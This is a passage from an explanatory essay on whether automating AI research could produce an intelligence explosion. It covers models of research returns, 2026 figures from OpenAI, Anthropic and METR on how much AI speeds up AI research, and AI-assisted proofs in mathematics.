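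While AI was improving rapidly, it would be hard to tell what kind of growth was under way. If AI improved by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, many people would conclude that it was heading for infinity. Ord shows that this pattern never reaches infinity, however long it continues. He therefore suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns against taking comfort from the absence of a singularity, since AI that merely made research ten times faster would produce a decade of progress every year.

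### More researchers than the work can use

The equation also assumes that research can always use more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimated how many AI researchers a single company might have. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that lasts up to eight hours. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to ten times in either direction. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

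If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and λ were 1.40, it would progress about 16,000 times as fast and do a year's work in about half an hour. No company could design, train and test a new model in half an hour, so λ can't stay at 1.40 at that scale. If λ were 0.5, progress would be about 32 times as fast, which is much easier to imagine.

The economist Phil Trammell thinks no constant value of λ can be right when the workforce is so large. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. The factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. Every set of tools limits how much research effort people can use at once.

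Some experiments are slow because each calculation needs the result of the one before, so extra chips don't speed them up. Coordination is another problem, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they have different ideas and learn from one another's results. Copies of one system tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. But AI researchers can share everything they know immediately, without the years of training people need, and developers may learn to make them think more differently from one another than people do.

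Trammell's model therefore adds the rate at which better technology raises the ceiling. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but a slower one. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may make growth faster without making it keep accelerating.

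Historical estimates of r can't show which of these will happen, because in the past there was usually more useful work than researchers to do it. An r above 1 therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion driven by software alone, though an r below 1 would still rule one out. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably cause an explosion. He proposes giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed time, to see when adding more agents stops helping.

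Computing power could set a tighter limit. AI systems doing research need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, according to the limited evidence available, software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms would not solve this on their own, because they make experiments and training more efficient by the same factor. However, developers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and if AI systems get better at this, they may rarely need large experiments. Nobody has the data to settle how large the experiments must be, which could determine whether an explosion is possible without more chips.

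A company may also want its AI researchers to do other things. In Li and colleagues' model, permanently moving half of them to other work delays infinity from 16.7 months to 44, but doesn't prevent it. To slow growth to an exponential, the company would have to move a larger share of them as they improved, reaching 47 per cent once the software was ten times as good as at the start and 85 per cent once it was a thousand times as good.

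Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues expect that from about 2028 the supply of Internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems already learn by attempting problems and checking their own answers. This method may work well for AI research, where agents can quickly test whether a change helps, but less well for biology, where they have to wait for results from the physical world.

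### Tasks that AI cannot do

If L = CA, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he divides AI research into tasks that depend on one another and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

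If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the work almost instantly and no task can substitute for another. The human researchers can then all work on the last 10 per cent, which makes research ten times as fast, but it can't go any faster until AI can do more of the tasks. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, and its AI workforce doesn't grow.

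In Tadepalli's model, an explosion therefore has two conditions:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

Here η (eta) is the percentage by which efficiency rises when the level of AI technology, A, rises by 1 per cent, and μ (mu) is the percentage by which the same rise shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The number σ (sigma) lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when progress on one task can more easily make up for a lack of progress on another. The condition on the left concerns efficiency, and is the same as r > 1 when η is 1. The condition on the right concerns capability. In this model an explosion can happen even though AI never does all the research, provided the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

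Tadepalli estimated where AI stands on each condition as a multiple of the threshold, so a value above 1 means the condition is met. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold. Comparing the two growth rates gives 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, his estimate is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

He then drew random values for all the uncertain quantities 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. In 37 per cent only efficiency fell short, in 7 per cent only capability did, and in 7 per cent both did. Tadepalli stresses that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, and calculates that knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove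 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

The capability figure depends on a measurement by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to better software. He infers from the spread of lengths among METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before.

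This may overstate AI's capability. Ord notes that METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, while research projects can last for months. A system that never failed at tasks like METR's might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience. If AI research requires those abilities, the human share of the work could stop shrinking, and capability could become the main obstacle after all.

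### Software and hardware together

Even if better software could not cause an explosion alone, software and hardware improving together might. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software helps AI design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined effects are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

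Two feedback loops that are each too weak to cause an explosion can cause one together. In a simplified case, AI does all the research on both software and chips, and better chips come into use immediately. C then rises along with A, and an explosion occurs if the returns ratios of the two fields add up to more than 1. Ratios of 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips would be enough.

A simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, reached a mathematical singularity within six years if AI did all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other fields. Tasks that are hard to automate didn't change this result as long as automation advanced fast enough, a condition much like Tadepalli's for capability. But Chan and colleagues point out that while a company can use better software almost at once, new chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

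The research organisation Forethought estimates in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* that the software loop has about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, compared with 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. If these judgements are roughly right, the fastest loop, software, is also the most likely to run out of gains, so an explosion that began there might have to wait for new factories before it could continue.

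### How far the limits are

The equation doesn't include the limits of computing, so Hawkins's objection that those limits would stop self-improving machines applies to it. Chan and colleagues write that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

Progress could stop well before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself. Ord lists several lower ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network far worse than the best possible AI. Training data may not contain what an AI system needs to learn some skills. The first system in the series might also have flaws that its successors can't overcome. So even an intelligence explosion might end with machines much less capable than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

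A measure of AI can even go to infinity without an unlimited increase in ability. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a system becomes perfectly reliable at some kind of task, that time becomes infinite, though its success rate has only risen from, say, 99.9 per cent to 100.

The table of doublings shows that the strength of Hawkins's objection depends on how far away the limit is. If the limit were eight times today's efficiency, explosive growth would reach it in 10.6 months and steady growth in 13.5, and Hawkins would be right that little had changed. If it were a million times, explosive growth would take 19 months and steady growth seven and a half years. Both would slow somewhat near the limit and end at the same efficiency, but explosive growth would give people about six years less to prepare. Chan and colleagues say it is uncertain how much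 progress is possible before AI reaches such limits.

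## How much AI now speeds up AI research

An intelligence explosion requires AI systems to do a growing share of AI research and to speed it up. AI companies rarely release data on either, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures about their own researchers, and Anthropic let outside evaluators study its internal records.

Some of the figures measure activity, such as the hours AI systems run or the code they write. Others measure output, such as a solved problem or a faster program. A few measure how quickly AI systems themselves improve. The case for an explosion depends on this pace, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

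### Hours of work and lines of code

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's research staff use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own for minutes or hours. In mid-August 2026, the agents together ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than the staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

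Running time measures activity, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a better way to train a model. OpenAI also sorted the agents' work by type and found that every type had grown since January, especially technical help and monitoring experiments. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the work.

The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. But OpenAI points out that its supply of computing power had also grown, so researchers might have run more experiments anyway. They seem to have wanted to run more experiments than they had chips for. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model that month for security reasons, the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week, and work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity.

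In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's programs as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May, Claude, the company's model, was writing more than 80 per cent of the new code. In October, Clark said the rate was almost ten times that of the company's first four years. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

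Coding is only part of research. If researchers spent 40 per cent of their time on code and AI made that part eight times as fast, they would finish their work about one and a half times as fast overall. People also have to check the code, and Anthropic expects human review to slow AI development if reviewers can't keep up with what Claude writes.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed tracking how much of the research AI performs. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision.

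This figure shows who does the work, but not how fast it gets done. If those tasks would have taken 26 per cent of the staff's time, and the staff spent all of that time on the remaining tasks, they would finish everything about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if supervising Claude took much time. It would be larger if Claude also sped up the tasks it didn't lead, which is likely, since the staff did about 90 per cent of their work in some collaboration with it.

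In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The staff were estimating their own output, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, criticised an earlier survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR added that its own research had shown how badly people answer such questions.

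A controlled trial avoids the problem by randomly assigning whether someone may use AI on each task. METR (2026) ran such a trial with software developers and found signs that newer models speed up their work, but the method has become unreliable. Developers who depend on AI avoid tasks they might have to do without it, and the time spent on one task is hard to measure when a developer runs several agents at once.

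### Tests with a fixed goal

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This large gain on one well-defined task doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its own models 52 times as fast, because engineers have presumably already removed much of the waste from the programs that train them.

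Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. It scored them on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

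Judgement about what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed its models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the human's in 51 per cent of cases. It preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, released five months later, in 64 per cent. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human could have done better, so the improvement between models is more informative than either figure, and the results don't show that the models have better judgement than its researchers.

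In everyday work, agents succeed more often than they used to but still need help. On the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, Claude's success rate, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose from about 26 to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

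### Algorithmic efficiency

AI improves because developers use more computing power and find better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures how good the methods are. If a new training method reaches last year's level of ability with half the computation, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. It corresponds roughly to A, the level of technology in the research equation.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, doubling every 4.6 months. At that rate, reaching a given ability would take about a sixth as much computation each year as it did the year before. To compare models that had taken different tests, they used a statistical method that places each model's ability and each test's difficulty on a single scale. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method can estimate a model's score even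 if the model has taken only some of the tests.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of training computation had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The total includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. The largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, since the disclosure covers only most of the models.

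If outsiders have overestimated computation by a growing factor, they have underestimated how fast methods improve, but their growth rates are still right if that factor has stayed constant. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better methods. Some of the progress credited to algorithms therefore also depends on chips.

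Algorithmic efficiency measures the pace of progress, but not how much of it is due to AI. It was already growing quickly when people did nearly all the research. AI's contribution would show up as an increase in the growth rate beyond what extra staff and chips would have produced.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR's staff would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. They worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*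 (2026).

Their main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

The choice of starting point can matter even more. When Anthropic fitted trends to its models up to Mythos Preview, growth nearly doubled if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5. If it began one model later, growth more than quadrupled, because the faster trend then depended on very few models.

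Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI ability has equal units. Nobody has shown that one point on a capability index is always the same amount of improvement, the way one degree Celsius is always the same rise in temperature. "Twice as fast" therefore means only twice as many points per year on this index. Progress might have sped up less on messier work, which a computer can't easily grade.

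Readers also can't check METR's reasoning in full, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic had reasons to care about the result. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, but a doubling would bring it to a threshold in its own safety policy.

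Anthropic meets its early warning threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

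METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is right and the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, AI's help alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times that level. Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the evaluators confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the cause. But people could also have produced the jump by devising a change in training methods.

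The blogger nostalgebraist makes this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale trial and error to work through problems step by step. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that the best scores in the industry began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the speed-up. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so the company might simply have got the same benefit later.

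This explanation fits the smaller figure of 1.4 for all developers, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. A single improvement in training would raise the pace once and leave it there, while a feedback loop should keep raising it.

Estimates of the speedup have risen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists an estimate of at least 1.5 times from a document published with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks before METR's report. It then lists about 1.7 times, and 1.9 times once METR included recent internal models. These estimates cover overlapping periods, so they may have risen because the data improved rather than because the pace is still increasing. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but a single doubling doesn't show that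 it will compound.

### Why the returns ratio is still unknown

Whether the acceleration compounds depends on the returns ratio, r, and none of these measurements gives its value. Li and colleagues describe OpenAI's figures as "operational indicators", not estimates of research labour or of r. To calculate r, researchers would need to know how much useful labour an agent adds in a workday, which nobody has established.

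The table shows how much this matters, using OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday and setting β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, to 1. The doubled pace of research is METR's estimate for total progress at Anthropic, attributed here to the extra labour for illustration.

| Value of an agent-workday, in human workdays | Total research labour (human staff = 1) | r, if this labour doubled the pace | Growth once AI does all the research |
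|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.49 | Percentage growth rate falls |
| 1/3 | 2.0 | 0.98 | Close to exponential |
| 1/5 | 1.6 | 1.44 | Explosive |

If the agents are less valuable, r is higher, because the same doubling would have come from less extra labour. The same data are compatible with both slowing progress and an explosion.

As with the historical estimates of r, some of the speedup may have come from the extra chips OpenAI's researchers gained along with the agents. A better training method that people devised could also have contributed. In either case, r would be lower than in the table.

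Another difficulty is that people still steer the research. Anthropic argues that this need not prevent "compounding acceleration", even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, because most progress comes from trying many small improvements. In Tadepalli's model, however, progress stops accelerating if the human share of the work stops shrinking. METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding Anthropic back, and the company's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon make major contributions without help. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is.

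Chan and colleagues used historical estimates of λ and β from Ho and Whitfill, who called in November 2025 for experiments to settle the question. A company could, for example, randomly assign different amounts of computing power and AI help to similar research teams, then compare what they discover. This would separate the effects of computing power and AI help, which have so far increased together. But it would hold some teams back, since they would have to work with less than the company could give them.

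It would take a long time to tell from the pace of progress whether AI software is improving steadily or accelerating itself. Li and colleagues worked out how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see. If each improvement makes the software 10 per cent better, and r is 1.39, their approximate formula gives about 29 for a 5 per cent chance of error. By then the software would be about fifteen times as efficient as at the start, and some 11 of the 16.7 months before the model reaches infinity would have passed. Real observers would need longer, because companies don't announce every improvement and nobody knows the starting rate exactly.

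## From better AI to faster science and technology

Faster AI research would produce better AI, but the Singularity thesis also requires faster progress in other technologies. Research involves building equipment, running experiments and waiting for results, as well as thinking. A machine that thinks a hundred times faster than a person doesn't make bacteria grow faster. How much technology speeds up therefore depends on how much of the work is thinking, and on how far extra thinking can compensate for the slowness of the rest.

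### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill, a philosopher, and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring as much technological progress in ten years as the world would make in a hundred at its recent pace. If the last century had gone that fast, people would have landed on the moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The ten years would begin soon after AI systems together match the research effort of all human researchers. In March 2025 they thought this likely within two decades and possible well within one.

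The argument compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human effort grows by at most 4 per cent a year. The estimate for AI multiplies two trends. The computing power needed to run a system of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, so the same chips could run ten times as many copies, and the supply of chips for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI systems doing research grow 25-fold a year.

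Such growth hardly matters while AI does little research, but it soon dominates the total. Suppose AI contributes 1 unit of research effort and people contribute 100. A year later AI contributes 25 and people 104, so the total has risen from 101 to 129. After another year AI contributes 625 and people 108, and the total is 733.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI effort grows 600 times as fast as human effort, because they compare annual growth rates of 2,400 per cent and 4 per cent. Measured by doubling time, AI effort would grow about 80 times as fast, doubling every 2.6 months while human effort doubles about every 18 years. The argument doesn't depend on either ratio. Tadepalli later estimated that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year instead of tenfold, but AI effort would still grow about sixfold a year at that rate.

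They used the research equation, with estimates for the whole economy of λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, to calculate how much effort a century of progress in a decade would take. With this λ, making progress ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times as many researchers. Because ideas would also become harder to find ten times as fast, the number of researchers would have to keep growing by 40 per cent a year instead of 4. After ten years, research effort would be about 620 times its starting level. If the increase is gradual, effort has to double roughly every year, which multiplies it by about a thousand over the decade. In their conservative case, AI effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. By their equation, that would produce more than three centuries of progress.

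These values put the returns ratio, λ/β, at 0.31, far below the value of 1 that an explosion needs. The argument doesn't depend on an explosion in technology as a whole, because the extra researchers come from better AI and more chips. But if AI effort levelled off, progress would slow down again, because ideas would keep getting harder to find.

The calculation so far treats research as only thinking. When MacAskill and Moorhouse add physical work, they count 70 per cent of research as thinking, based on labour's share of research spending, and assume that more thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment. By their formula, ten times as much thinking in the same laboratories makes research about 3.3 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it about 1,400 times as fast. The second figure is hard to believe, for much the same reason that Trammell doubts a huge AI workforce could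 all find useful work.

In a footnote, they try a formula based on a point from Trammell, in which progress increasingly has to wait for experiments that can't be run in parallel. Under this formula, ten million times as much effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas don't get harder to find. They concede that "the case no longer seems clear" then, though they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

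### Amodei's limits on intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, started from what extra intelligence can't replace. The essay shares only its title with the critical account of Kurzweil's forecasts discussed earlier. Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He rejected both the idea that such systems would transform the world within seconds or days, which he called "the Singularity", and the idea that they would add very little.

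An air force that has run out of planes gains little from training more pilots. Amodei suggested thinking about intelligence in the same way, and asking what would run short once it became plentiful. He listed five limits:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them.
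- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a very powerful AI could forecast the paths of three bodies orbiting one another only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments, which have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- The laws of physics set limits that nobody can get round, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

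Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, though not around the laws of physics. For example, it might design a bigger particle accelerator, or use cells in a dish to learn what now requires experiments on live animals.

Amodei worked this out in most detail for biology. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. One such tool is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that comes from the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known of the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Amodei concluded that biology had lacked insight more than equipment, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. Biologists would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He was very sceptical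 that they could make 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because CRISPR's potential is much easier to see now than it was in the 1980s. Biologists at the time knew of many unexplained features of bacteria, and finding the useful one would have taken experiments as well as insight.

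### What one slow step does to a project

Suppose a project takes ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the nine years shrink to about 33 days, but the experiments still take a year. The project now takes 1.09 years, so it runs about 9 times as fast. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

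| Share of the work that speeds up | Whole project if that share runs 10 times as fast | If it runs 100 times as fast | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Once thinking is fast, cutting the number of experiments can speed up a project more than making the thinking even faster. If AI did the nine years of thinking 1,000 times faster instead of 100, the project would run 9.9 times as fast. If AI did the thinking 100 times faster but needed only half as many experiments, the project would run 17 times as fast. A field with enough laboratories could also run many projects at once, and so make more discoveries each year without finishing any single project sooner.

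MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the average pace of progress can rise sharply even if some fields stay slow. If fields that account for a tenth of all progress become 100 times as fast and the others stay the same, the average pace rises to about 11 times what it was. By this measure, they acknowledge, the world could make a century of progress in a decade with no progress in medicine or particle physics.

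Averaging across fields works only if they advance separately. If a better battery needs new theory, new simulations and a year of tests, faster theory shortens only one part of the work, and the other parts limit the total speedup (Amdahl's law). MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that a field can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive, which reduces its weight in the average.

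MacAskill and Moorhouse's better answer is that thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed. AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years choosing the most informative experiments. They could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output, although experiments also reveal details that the predictions leave out.

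### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can speed up a whole field. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the speedup to May 2026, when an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Williams calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved.

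In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. As Li and colleagues explain, the proof shows that under the equations of fluid flow, a fluid subject to a smooth external force can develop a mathematical singularity within a finite time. According to Klainerman, the work reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing.

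The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6 address 372 problems. The company had given its model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Li and colleagues trace the withdrawal to a sign error. The error rate may be higher than three in 722, because readers can't find every mistake in a day and only some of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check.

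OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on October 26, reported more results, including a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room it takes to turn a needle around, and human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only in 2025.

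Another result was that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of values. Computer scientists had relied on it to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have lost their support. But a method can beat exponential growth and still be far too slow to use, so a major theoretical advance may do little for technology at first.

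On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The 1859 conjecture sets a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread, and Williams calls it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of computer code. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and confirmed it the next day.

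Few people had expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of 2026.

It is less clear how much time AI saved on the proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They are still checking it. If it is correct, AI brought the discovery forward by months at most, and the forecasters had underestimated human mathematicians as well as AI.

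It is also too early to tell whether the pace of 2026 will last. Mathematicians had been collecting open problems for centuries, and a much better AI system can solve many of them at once. After that, progress depends on how quickly AI systems improve relative to the difficulty of the remaining problems, and on how quickly people or machines think of new problems worth solving.

### Why checkable fields moved first

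Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes how Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to check and recheck their work by hand. People still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the one they meant to prove (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). That is far less work than reading 17 million lines. Tao credited this kind of checking with making AI and mass participation a net gain for mathematics, in a remark that Lean (2026) posted on social media.

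Failed attempts in mathematics also use up only computing power. OpenAI's model produced nothing publishable on about ten of every eleven problems. A chemist who had to spend a month in the laboratory on each failed attempt could not work that way. Reliable checking also lets AI systems learn from their own attempts. Nearly all the work of proving a theorem is thinking and checking, and machines can now do both, so mathematics belongs near the bottom row of the table above.

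Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). OpenAI describes its own manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

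This matters for acceleration because later discoveries often build more on the ideas in a proof than on the fact that a statement is true. Klainerman gives the example of Niels Henrik Abel, who proved in the nineteenth century that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, using the symmetries of an equation's solutions, and his theory transformed algebra. If AI mostly produces results like Abel's, mathematics as a whole will speed up less than the count of solved problems suggests. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects that within a few years AI will also propose insightful definitions and conjectures. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible, and the proofs published so far don't settle the matter.

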